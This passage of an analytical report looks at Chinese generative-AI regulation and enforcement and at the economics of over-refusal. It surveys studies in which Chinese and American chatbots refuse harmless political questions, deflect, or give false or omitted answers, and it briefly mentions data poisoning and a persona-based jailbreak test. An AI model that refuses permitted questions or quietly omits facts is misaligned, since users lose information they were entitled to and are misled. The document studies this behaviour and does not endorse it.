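A bigger problem for this reply is that Article 4 uses "effective measures" in its items on discrimination and on transparency and accuracy, but not in its item on the core socialist values. Even if Angela Zhang is right, the phrase protects a provider whose chatbot gets a date wrong, but not one whose chatbot harms the nation's image.

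China's general law on administrative penalties offers better support. Since 2021 it has excused parties that can prove they weren't at fault, unless another law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. A careful provider could rely on this, but it would have to convince the same regulator that approves its products. Zou and Zhang propose a clearer solution, a "safe harbour" that would exempt providers from liability under set conditions. American copyright law has a similar rule for internet companies that promptly remove infringing material after a valid notice.

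### What the authorities have done

Enforcement comes mostly in campaigns. The CAC launched a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI on 30 April 2025, according to Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *China Launches Special Campaign*. The first phase dealt with illegal applications and the labelling of AI-generated content, and the second with uses such as spreading rumours and pornography. Xinhua published the first results in June, in *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025).

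A four-month campaign followed in 2026. According to an announcement on gov.cn, officials would check whether large models were properly registered, how they were reviewed for safety and whether their training data was secure. They would also target "digital swill", meaning low-grade AI content with muddled logic or harmful values. The law firm Merits & Tree reproduces the CAC's statement on the first phase, and the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives later figures, apparently for the second phase.

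| | First results, 2025 | First phase, 2026 | Second phase, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products or apps | over 3,500 | over 14,000 | 2,400 |
| Items of content | over 960,000 | over 6 million | over 5.6 million |
| Accounts | over 3,700 | over 26,000 | 49,000 |

The totals for the first phase of 2026 are four to seven times the first results of 2025. Part of the increase may be due to the growth of AI, since the number of nationally filed services nearly tripled between June 2025 and October 2026.

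Local enthusiasm also seems to matter. In June 2025, eight days before the national figures came out, TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reported that Shanghai had removed about 2,700 AI agents and more than 820,000 posts. If both sets of figures count the same things, Shanghai accounted for about 77% of the products and 85% of the posts in the national totals. Shanghai may have been unusually strict, or other places may have been slow to report.

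Most of the targets had little to do with political answers. Shanghai's regulator went after tools that undress people in photographs, unauthorised copies of faces and voices, and unregistered services. So the campaigns are better evidence of how hard officials work to control AI in general than of how they apply the values clause to chatbots.

Some companies did change their models or filters. 360 worked on its political filter. According to the CAC's report on the 2025 campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, the model developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and set strict rules for collecting text from the web.

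The CAC's July 2026 statement names five more companies and praises leading platforms for fulfilling their responsibility:

- Huawei added a check on AI filing and labelling to its app store.
- Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and its matching of digital fingerprints, which can recognise known files.
- Zhipu built a model that reviews more than one type of content, such as text and images.
- MiniMax identified and blocked attempts to write viruses and phishing software.
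- DeepSeek added software that looks for anomalies in its training data.

DeepSeek probably made its change in response to one of the campaign's targets, "data poisoning", in which someone plants misleading material for a model to learn from. Of the five changes, Alibaba's keyword blocking seems the most likely to affect an ordinary political question, but the statement doesn't specify the keywords.

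Published penalties for established companies have been fairly mild. In April 2026, regulators punished three platforms for failing to label AI-generated content properly. The measures included inquiries, warnings, correction orders and penalties for the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). In the second quarter of 2025, Guangdong's regulator summoned 187 websites and platforms for interviews, warned 19 and fined 12, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT Bi-monthly Update* (2025). Fines can still be substantial for a small firm. A platform in Hainan had to pay 400,000 yuan, including a late-payment surcharge, after it failed in its primary responsibility and obscene material spread.

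The Guangdong cases included an AI app that had generated vulgar content. The regulator also faulted the company for inadequate review and for having no security management system or emergency plan. Officials looked at the company's precautions as well as its output, which is some evidence against the critics. But Bird & Bird's summary of the case doesn't identify the app or the offending text, so a competitor could learn from it that a review system is needed, but not what counts as vulgar.

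Counting only fines and warnings also leaves out the harshest outcome, removal. A large company can survive a warning about labels, but a developer whose only app is removed from the stores may go out of business. The campaign totals don't show how many of the 14,000 products came from developers with only one app, or how many products later returned.

### The 2026 rules on human-like services

The rules on AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, state the doctrine in words the Interim Measures never use. Article 9 requires providers to implement "primary responsibility" for the security of their services, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*. Providers must have enough content management staff and technology for the type and size of the service. They must also assess its security when they launch it and when it passes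 one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

The rules repeat the duty to follow the core socialist values in two places. Article 11 requires training data to conform to these values, which the Interim Measures don't require. Article 8 bans content that "runs counter to the core socialist values", listing it alongside subversion, terrorism, obscenity and rumours.

This list is hard to reconcile with the national standard, which defines a violation of the values as exactly the other kinds of content on the list. Under that definition, the separate ban on violating the values would add almost nothing. A user might ask an AI companion to play a cynical deserter who thinks patriotism is for fools. The character incites nobody and spreads no rumours, so it might pass the standard's tests, but an official could easily conclude that it runs counter to patriotism.

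Other parts of the rules are much more precise. A companion service must remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use, and it may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. If a user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide, the provider must offer help and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. A company can check whether it has met these requirements without guessing at an official's views.

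The penalties bring back a fine that the CAC proposed for all generative AI in April 2023 and then dropped. Where other laws set no penalty, a companion provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, risks an order to stop the service and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers someone's life or health and harm has occurred. Two companies with the same faulty safeguards could therefore pay different amounts, depending on whether their users were harmed.

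## Why uncertain liability leads providers to refuse too much

A Chinese provider risks punishment for a bad answer but usually very little for refusing a harmless question. If it can't tell which answers officials will object to, it may find it safest to refuse more than the law requires. Legal scholars described this incentive well before chatbots, mostly for websites that host users' posts. Their work also explains when the same uncertainty makes companies careless.

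### Collateral censorship

A government can suppress speech by punishing the speakers or by threatening the companies that carry their words. The legal scholar Jack Balkin describes the second method in Balkinization's *Old School/New School Speech Regulation* (2014). Collateral censorship occurs when a company suppresses lawful speech because the state would punish it for carrying unlawful speech. Balkin adds that companies often help governments even without a direct threat, hoping to reduce legal uncertainty and keep their business simple.

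The threat of a lawsuit gives both websites and their users a reason to keep quiet, but Felix Wu (2011) argues in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* that a website will give up speech that the original speaker would have defended. Suppose an accountant posts on a financial message board that her employer is faking its profits. She has seen the accounts, and she may want to warn investors or get revenge. The board's operator hasn't seen the accounts, has thousands of other posts to check, and loses almost no advertising revenue by deleting one post. It will probably delete hers, even if it is true.

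Chinese law treats an AI provider as the producer of its chatbot's answers, so in legal terms a provider that refuses a question is censoring itself. In *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, Balkin (2018) sees no special problem with holding a newspaper liable for its reporters' work, because a newspaper has an interest in defending what it publishes. Wu would also treat a company as a speaker if it has a speaker's incentives.

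But a chatbot's provider has incentives much like the message board's. Nobody at Alibaba is likely to take pride in one paragraph about a factory strike, or to have checked whether it is true. The company earns about the same whether or not the chatbot writes the paragraph, and the user who wanted to know about the strike loses the most from a refusal.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, apply the idea to language models. They predict that developers will refuse too broadly if they are liable for answering too much but not for answering too little. In their experiments, models refused some criticism that had nothing to do with organising people. They also point out that a refusal is harder to detect than a deleted post. Outsiders can find and count missing posts, but only the user who asked sees a refusal. Public criticism, which may restrain a social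 media platform, is therefore likely to restrain a chatbot less.

### A model of one question

A short calculation shows how much difference the uncertainty can make. Let p be the chance that officials judge an answer to be a violation, L the cost of the sanction and B the gain from answering. If refusing costs nothing, the provider does better by refusing when

pL > B

The numbers that follow are illustrative. If an answer is worth 1 to the provider and the sanction costs it 200, the provider refuses whenever p is above 1/200, or 0.5%. It will therefore refuse even if there is a 99% chance that nobody would object to the answer.

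A vague rule makes officials more likely to object to answers to questions that are almost certainly harmless. Suppose officials only occasionally object to such answers by mistake under a clear rule, but are ten times as likely to do so under a vague one when the answer touches on politics.

| Type of question | Number | p under a clear rule | p under a vague rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly forbidden | 20 | 95% | 95% |
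| Ordinary, about politics | 300 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Ordinary, about anything else | 680 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The provider refuses 20 questions under the clear rule and 320 under the vague one. Officials would have objected to only about three of the extra 300 answers, so about 297 of those refusals are needless. The users' questions are the same in both cases, and no official has told the provider to refuse more of them.

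Now suppose the provider also pays a penalty R whenever it refuses a harmless question. The chance that a question is harmless is 1 − p, so the provider refuses when

pL > B + (1 − p)R

With R = 5, this becomes 200p > 1 + 5(1 − p), or 205p > 6. The provider now refuses only when p is above about 2.9%, so it answers all 300 ordinary political questions, and officials object to about three of the answers. A penalty of 5 changes the decision on all 300 even though the sanction for a bad answer is 40 times as large.

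Chinese regulation contains only a weak version of R, because the provider chooses the questions that its chatbot must be able to answer. A provider may also lose users to other chatbots when it refuses needlessly. The size of this penalty depends on how many rivals would have answered.

A sanction of 200 is also far too low to represent a suspension. If a service gives 10 million answers a day, each worth 1, a month's suspension costs it 300 million. If one answer could trigger that suspension, the provider would refuse any question with a p above one in 300 million. Officials probably rarely suspend services over single answers, so the true p may also be tiny, and companies can hardly know it. The model is therefore better at predicting the direction of a vague rule's effect on refusals than its size.

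The probability p also combines two uncertainties: whether officials will notice an answer and whether they will condemn it if they do. A 10% chance of notice and a 5% chance of condemnation give a p of 0.5%, as do a 1% chance of notice and a 50% chance of condemnation, so the two cases are identical in the model. But Feldman and Teichman (2009), in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, show that people respond differently to uncertainty about what the law means and uncertainty about whether it will be enforced. The staff who write a chatbot's rules may also respond differently to the two.

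### When uncertainty leads to too little compliance

A chatbot can answer fully, refuse, or do something in between, such as giving a shorter answer or leaving out the awkward parts. Calfee and Craswell study choices of this kind, where a company can be a little more or a little less careful, in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. They returned to the subject in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

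One example is a railway whose sparks may set fire to nearby fields. It can increase its profit by running more trains or spending less on equipment that catches sparks, but both raise the risk of fire. The law requires "reasonable" care, and the railway learns only afterwards what a court considers reasonable.

Let x be the amount of risk the railway takes, B(x) its gain and H(x) the expected damage to others. F(x) is the chance that a court finds x too high, in which case the railway pays for all the damage. (Calfee and Craswell write L where this version has H.) The railway's expected profit is

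B(x) − F(x)H(x)

Let x* be the best level of risk for society as a whole. At that level, a little more risk gains the railway exactly as much as it costs everybody else, so B′(x*) = H′(x*). The railway's own profit from a little more risk is then

[1 − F(x*)]H′(x*) − F′(x*)H(x*)

The railway takes too much risk if this expression is positive and is too careful if it is negative. The part before the minus sign represents the chance that the court finds in the railway's favour, in which case the railway doesn't pay for the extra damage. The part after the minus sign represents the benefit of avoiding liability altogether. Being slightly more careful reduces the chance that the railway will have to pay anything, including for fires that would have happened anyway.

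Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that F is 20%, H′ is 10, F′ is 0.05 and H is 300. The result is 8 − 15 = −7, so the railway is too careful. If H is 100, the result is 8 − 5 = 3, and the railway is careless. The same uncertainty can make a company too careful or careless, depending on how much it has to pay for a slight violation.

Calfee and Craswell show that, in a simple case where courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient, companies are usually too careful. They are careless only if the best level of risk is close to zero, so that there is little damage to pay for. Companies that dislike risk are more careful still. A start-up with one chatbot may therefore refuse more requests than Alibaba would, even if both expect the same average loss.

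For a chatbot, x could be how frankly it describes a factory strike. Leaving out one sentence may barely change the effect on the public but noticeably reduce the chance that an official objects. A suspension also harms the provider about as much whether the answer went slightly or far over the limit, so it resembles a fixed fine. A fixed fine makes a company too careful if the fine is larger than H′(x*)/F′(x*), which is 10/0.05 = 200 with the numbers above.

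The result changes if a company has to pay only for the extra harm it caused by falling short of the required care. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, illustrates this with the legal scholar Kahan's example of a fence around a cricket ground. Suppose the ideal fence is ten feet high but every judge mistakenly requires eleven. The owner of a ten-foot fence pays only for balls that an eleven-foot fence would have stopped, since the others would have escaped anyway. That costs less than another foot of fence, so the owner builds the ideal fence and accepts the occasional bill. Calfee and Craswell agree that under this rule uncertainty never produces too much care, and may produce too little. A Chinese provider lacks this protection, because a suspension also stops all the answers that nobody objected to.

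Extreme uncertainty can also make companies careless. Schwartz explains that companies generally take too much care unless the people who judge them vary greatly in their views. If officials condemned answers almost at random, a provider would gain little by making its chatbot more cautious, because a bland answer would be nearly as dangerous as a frank one. Link's argument about fear is therefore limited, because vagueness makes people careful only as long as they believe care will help.

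Schwartz also describes models in which a company decides only whether to obey. Suppose obeying costs 60 and the sanction is 100. If officials punish every offender and nobody else, obeying saves the company 100, so it obeys. If they punish only 70% of offenders and mistakenly punish 20% of the companies that obeyed, obeying lowers the expected sanction by only 50, from 70 to 20. That is less than the cost of obeying, so the company breaks the rule.

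A small developer may face this sort of choice when it decides whether to file with the CAC. If filing is expensive and even filed services get into trouble, the developer might risk operating without filing. The same legal uncertainty could then lead some providers to refuse too much and others to ignore the system. The targets of Shanghai's 2025 campaign included unregistered services, although their owners may not have known the rules.

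Calfee and Craswell conclude that if companies are already too careful, the penalty should be a smaller multiple of the harm than economists have traditionally recommended, and the multiple may be less than one. The traditional multiple makes up for the offenders who escape, so if officials catch one in ten, the penalty is ten times the harm. In the model of one question, a twentyfold rise in L, like the recent one in the maximum fine under China's Cybersecurity Law, lowers the point at which the provider refuses from 0.5% to 0.025%. The provider then refuses all 980 ordinary questions in the table, even under the clear rule.

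In *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov argue that when the law becomes less certain, a company may adjust its precautions only slightly, and gain little by doing so, but still suffer from the greater chance that a regulator will disapprove. This helps to explain why large companies sometimes accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear. A summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) adds that more uncertainty harms companies when regulators are more likely to act on larger violations. Chinese officials probably act this way too, so a provider might prefer a long published list of forbidden subjects to a short duty to uphold harmony.

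### Removal under copyright and hate speech law

Schwartz warns that little evidence exists on how often legal errors happen or how companies respond to them. Social media and other websites provide some evidence, because they faced similar choices for years before chatbots existed.

R Street, an American think tank, objects that the safe harbour in American copyright law lets an accusation force the removal of content without any court finding that the user did something wrong. A website risks an expensive lawsuit if it ignores a copyright notice, but usually loses very little by obeying a mistaken one.

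Wu cites a study by Urban and Quilter in which more than 30% of the copyright notices raised substantial questions about the legal claim. Websites therefore receive many doubtful demands, but the study doesn't show that 30% of removals were wrong, because some of the doubtful claims may have been valid and websites may have rejected others.

According to Balkin, Germany's 2017 Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required social media companies to take down many kinds of speech, including hate speech, within 24 hours of a complaint. He expects companies under this pressure to be cautious and remove lawful speech as well. A short deadline makes this more likely, because a moderator who has no time to investigate a doubtful post can't become more confident that it is lawful.

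The number of removals can't show whether Balkin is right about NetzDG. If a platform deletes 1,000 posts after complaints, all of them may have been illegal, or half may have been lawful insults. To find out, someone would have to check each deleted post against German criminal law, but outsiders can rarely see the posts.

### Keyword lists and the Weibo records

Chinese platforms offer evidence closer to the case of chatbots. They generally censor automatically with keyword lists, according to ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship*. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab have found that these lists differ widely from one company to another. This suggests that companies make many of the decisions themselves, as the model assumes, because the lists should be nearly identical if the authorities gave every company the same complete list.

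If one platform blocks a strike leader's name and another doesn't, the stricter one may be overcomplying or the looser one may be breaking the rules, so differences between blocklists don't prove that companies block too much. Other examples are clearer evidence of excess. Around the 2017 Party Congress, WeChat blocked neutral and possibly even favourable references to government policies, along with criticism. ChinaFile reports that in 2022 Microsoft's search engine Bing withheld search suggestions the Chinese government considered sensitive, and did so for users in the United States and Canada as well as China. Microsoft may not have intended this, but a filter built for one country can easily affect people elsewhere.

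The best evidence from inside a platform is several hundred pages of records that a former employee of Weibo's censorship department gave to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ). The records, described in CPJ's *The business of censorship* (2016), cover most of the department's orders from April 2011 to late 2014. Weibo's parent company, Sina, declined to verify them.

In January 2013, journalists at the newspaper Southern Weekly discovered that somebody had rewritten their new year editorial to praise the Party. They protested on Weibo, and many users supported them. Weibo's managers told its censors to remove attacks on the provincial propaganda chief but added that "ordinary negative posts do not need to be censored". The next day, they told the censors not to be stricter than Tencent, which ran a competing service. Four days into the affair, the instructions were mainly to stop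 people sharing posts, hide the most extreme ones, and avoid "overkill".

The model of one question explains this restraint fairly well. An angry user whose post disappeared could move to Tencent, so Sina faced a version of R from competition, without a regulator imposing it. Sina could also stop users from sharing a post, or hide it from everyone but its author, who wouldn't know that anything had happened. Managers generally chose the mildest measure they thought would work.

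They were much stricter when the danger was greater. After a deadly attack on a police station in Xinjiang in July 2011, they told staff to censor posts that blamed the police or ethnic policy, and warned them that the police were watching. Sina had good reason to be afraid, because the authorities had closed Fanfou, China's earliest microblogging service, for 16 months in 2009 and 2010 after its users posted about riots in the same region.

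*The limits of commercialized censorship in China* (Miller, 2018) used leaked documents from Sina Weibo to find that the company disobeyed 16% of the government's directives, mainly because it worried about being stricter than Tencent. CIMA, an American media research organisation, likewise reports that Chinese platforms have quietly shielded users from some censorship in response to market incentives.

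The 16% figure is strong evidence that competition can lead a company to censor less than officials want. It is weaker evidence about vague rules because, according to the former employee, the orders to remove particular posts or accounts were usually clear and urgent. Sina also received much vaguer guidance after one of its staff attended government meetings to study the "spirit" of larger ones. When guidance is vague, a company has to guess the risk of disobeying before deciding whether to take it.

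Miller also found that divisions within the Chinese state increased disobedience. The former employee said that even the Ministry of Agriculture could order Weibo to remove posts. A company that takes orders from many agencies may find it safer to ignore the weaker ones, so fragmented authority can also lead to undercompliance.

### What pushes providers to answer more

Political questions probably matter less to a chatbot's business than they did to Weibo's, even though competition among chatbots is intense and a user who gets a useless answer can switch apps within seconds. Many people used Weibo to follow and argue about the news, so heavy censorship damaged its main product. Someone who uses a chatbot for homework or programming may never ask about a strike or notice that the chatbot refuses such questions.

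Refusing to discuss a popular subject hurts the provider far more, because a chatbot that declined questions about housing prices or medical treatment would annoy large numbers of customers every day. Under the model, over-refusal should therefore be worst on political questions that few people ask. If rival chatbots refuse the same questions, even a user who cares about politics has little reason to switch. Sina's managers took Tencent's strictness as an upper limit for their own, but AI companies that all fear suspension might treat the strictest competitor as the safest example to follow.

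Chinese leaders also want useful AI, which should make them reluctant to punish every mistake. Abiri and Huang report that a meeting of the Party's Politburo stressed the need to avoid the risks of generative AI while using it for economic growth. They also describe an early period of China's internet economy, which Chinese scholars call the "illegal rise", when companies tested the limits of the law and officials tolerated and sometimes supported this. Providers that remember those years might expect officials to tolerate some mistakes from a useful product.

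Abiri and Huang write that officials later moved from tolerance towards prevention and control as companies kept pushing, especially where the political stakes were high. An AI company may reasonably expect more patience over copyright than over Xinjiang. Officials who want better chatbots for factories and hospitals have no particular reason to want frank answers about protests.

Weak enforcement has a more direct effect, because a provider gains by giving even an answer that plainly breaks Article 4 if the chance of being caught is low enough. If officials catch one such answer in 500, p is 0.2%, which is below the 0.5% at which the provider in the model starts to refuse. Officials can't read most chatbot answers, and penalties so far have been mild, so L may often be low as well.

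The CAC can partly make up for this by testing the questions it cares about most. An inspector who asks a chatbot 100 questions about national leaders will learn a lot about how it handles them, even if nobody reads its answers to the public. For such questions, p may be much higher than an estimate based on the number of published penalties.

The gain from answering also varies. Suppose users will pay for sexual role-play, so that an answer is worth 20 instead of 1. With a sanction of 200, the provider keeps answering until p reaches 10%. An answer about a 1989 protest earns almost nothing extra, so a much smaller risk is enough to make the provider refuse. The same company could therefore be too strict about political history and too lax about pornography, though the national standard places both under the core socialist values. The CAC's campaigns, which rarely concerned political answers,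 fit this pattern.

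## How often Chinese models refuse, deflect or answer falsely

Given their providers' incentives, Chinese chatbots will probably refuse political questions often, and several research teams have measured how often they do. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They drew the topics from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Most questions ask for basic information about a person or event, such as the journalist Gao Yu or the 2011 protests in Wukan. One asks how the government restricts online content that doesn't conform to the core socialist values.

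Each model received every question in 100 separate conversations (fewer for Baidu's Ernie Bot), in random order. Seven of the nine models date from 2023 and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, from 2025, so the results are a better guide to the first Chinese chatbots than to current ones.

### Refusals

When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o never did.

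Pan and Xu counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". The list also includes "I do not know", so some of the refusals may reflect missing information. This could explain why an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 2 had the highest rate among the American models, but it is unlikely to explain a rate of 60%.

According to the supplement to Pan and Xu's study, Baichuan's model most often refused questions about democracy movements, such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, followed by ethnic issues and local protests. It rarely refused questions about historical events, national leaders or government policies, and the other Chinese models followed a similar pattern. Pan and Xu used programming interfaces, so they probably missed some of the filters in consumer apps. Their figures also exclude cases where a service shut down a whole conversation.

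*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. Earlier research had found 20 of these issues to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on those 20 issues, in both English and Chinese, but less than 3% of all the pages. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused more pages overall (3.9%), often giving the text's length as the reason. It refused only 4.9% of the pages on the 20 censored issues, and GPT-5 refused 0.4% of them.

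DeepSeek was therefore not especially cautious in general. It was also consistent. Dai and colleagues reran their test over several months and found only seven English pages that DeepSeek sometimes repeated and sometimes refused, compared with 173 for GPT-4.1.

### False answers and omissions

A model can also answer a question without informing the user. Pan and Xu called an answer "completely inaccurate" if it lacked the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. DeepSeek had the highest rate of such answers, about 22%. Baichuan and ChatGLM had rates of about 8%, within the 6% to 10% range of the American models.

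Baichuan's low figure is probably misleading. If it is a share of all replies, including refusals, then about a fifth of the answers Baichuan's model gave were completely inaccurate, compared with about a third for DeepSeek. The scoring method matched human judgments only 83% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

One Chinese model falsely described Liu Xiaobo, a Chinese dissident who died in state custody, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology, although the question called him a Nobel Peace Prize winner. This could be an effect of censorship, but language models also invent facts about people who appear little in their training data. The model's answer about internet censorship looks more deliberate. It left out the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, and described the government as managing the internet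 in accordance with the law.

Deflections of this kind may be more common in Chinese. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese-developed models shifted from refusing towards deflecting when asked in Chinese instead of English. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* reports that DeepSeek's explicit refusals were rarer than its omissions. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar shift in models that interpret images.

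Omissions and false answers may do more harm than refusals, because the user has less reason to look elsewhere. Pan and Xu expect people who know little about politics to be harmed the most. Someone who knows who Liu Xiaobo was will spot a false answer about him, but a student who has just come across his name may not.

### True claims that are critical of China

More recent evidence comes from 2026 models. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether models would help spread state propaganda. As a check, it also asked 19 models to write social media posts in English about 50 uncontroversial facts and 50 factual claims critical of China. One critical claim was that the Chinese military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

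| Model | Posts on uncontroversial facts | Posts critical of China | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% | 78 |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% | 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 62% | 10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98% | 90% | 8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% | 7 |

A post that toned down the claim counted as a failure, so the drops include some evasion as well as refusals. Part of Kimi's drop came from a filter run by Moonshot, Kimi's developer, which blocked 55 of the 200 requests critical of China before the model could answer. But Kimi wrote a suitable post for only about a third of the other 145.

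The exception is GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai). It wrote almost all the critical posts, which an average for Chinese models would hide. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refuse otherwise identical requests more often when the place name is China. They also warn that the overall gap between Chinese and American models depends on which ones researchers compare.

### The law or the training data

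Chinese models differ from American ones in more than the law that applies to them. For example, their developers may train them on more text from the censored Chinese internet. Pan and Xu reasoned that if this text caused the refusals, models should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. This is evidence against the training text explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because a model can apply what it learned from Chinese text when it answers in English.

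Pan and Xu also separately examined 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, China's Charity Law and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions, so Chinese models aren't simply less capable or more cautious about everything. But the researchers had checked that information on these subjects was available on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, so Chinese training data probably covers them well too. Censored training data could therefore also produce a smaller gap on these questions.

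ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, had the lowest refusal rate of the four. This suggests that the regulation mattered, but one model isn't enough evidence to be sure. Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its openness. GLM 5.2 makes that explanation a little more plausible, since it belongs to the same family and is still unusually open years after the Measures took effect.

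Pan and Xu compared existing models and couldn't vary the law while keeping everything else the same, so they don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

The most serious rival explanation is that models learn the state's views from its media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a large public collection of training text for passages from state-scripted news and the Party's study app. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

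The researchers then trained Llama 2 on news articles that the Chinese state had scripted. After 6,400 training examples, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on similar subjects had a weaker effect. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. After 64,000 examples, the retrained model answered that China is a democratic country.

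Commercial American models show signs of the same influence. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, and research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese to be more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time, as they would by chance. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely their training experiment resembles how companies train their models.

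State media could therefore account for some of the slant and omissions in Chinese models without any decision by a provider, but they explain refusals much less well. GPT-3.5 gave more favourable answers in Chinese, but it refused none of Pan and Xu's questions. In the Wikipedia test, DeepSeek was given the full text, so it needed no prior knowledge of the subject, but it refused almost a third of the pages on sensitive Chinese issues. Filters or training to refuse explain this much better than gaps in the training data do.

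Even if providers built in most of the refusals on purpose, vague wording may not be the reason. A law that clearly banned any mention of the 1989 protests would produce the same refusals on that subject. To attribute the refusals to vagueness, researchers would need to show that models also refuse things the state allows.

### American models and authoritarian leaders

American models are also more reluctant to criticise some governments than others. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models, two of them from DeepSeek. It asked them for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. The models refused 34% of requests about the five places that actively punish such criticism, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and 14% of requests about the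 five freer places.

| Model | Refusals, restrictive places | Refusals, freer places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 23% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. The gap in refusals was about the same for the DeepSeek models as for Llama and Gemini 3 Pro, so a model's reluctance to criticise China's leaders isn't enough to show that Chinese law is responsible. But the researchers ran all the models on Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, so any filters on DeepSeek's own servers wouldn't have affected the results.

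The Board doesn't know what caused the gap. The models often mentioned the danger to protesters or the laws of the country concerned, but a model's account of its own behaviour isn't reliable. Local law can't be the whole explanation, because Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate despite its strong protection of free speech. Sympathy for repressive governments also seems an unlikely cause, because when the models did give an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of the freer places.

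Asking for a flyer is also different from asking a factual question. The GPT models in Pan and Xu's study answered almost every question about Chinese politics, so the American models' caution may have more to do with campaigning than with information. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, notes that neither the Board's findings nor those of Waight and colleagues show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies.

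### What experts count as a violation

Under Chinese rules, a refusal can be the correct response, so Cui and colleagues at Tongji University in Shanghai scored compliance and refusal separately when they tested 20 models. They took 2,100 of their 2,303 questions from an existing Chinese safety test and wrote the other 203 about China's constitution. Three language models judged the answers using notes based on legal experts' corrections.

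Five of the 11 foreign models met the study's threshold for compliance. Claude 4.5 scored 98.3%, compared with 98.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 86.4% for a small DeepSeek model. Foreign models can do well because much of the test covers subjects such as discrimination and commercial violations, where Chinese and foreign norms overlap. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was widest on the constitution and the core socialist values.

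Cui and colleagues also separately tested how models respond to attempts to trick them. Without any tricks, the foreign models refused 89% of the questions and the Chinese models 80%. When the researchers told the models to adopt a persona that despises the core socialist values, the Chinese models' refusal rate rose to 98% and their compliance rose slightly, while the foreign models' compliance fell from 89% to 75%.

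To check the automatic judges, three legal experts independently labelled 249 answers. Their agreement score of 0.610 is a Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. If A is the share of paired verdicts that agree and E is the share that would agree by chance, then

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

The study's error rates imply that a majority of the experts judged about 22 of the 249 answers (8.8%) non-compliant. If each expert rejected answers at about that rate, any two would agree 84% of the time by chance, mostly because both would approve nearly every answer. A kappa of 0.610 would then mean that they agreed about 94% of the time.

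The agreement is much weaker on violations. On the same assumptions, if one expert judged an answer to be a violation, a second would agree only about 64% of the time. A legal duty is hard to follow if people who know the law disagree this often about what violates it.

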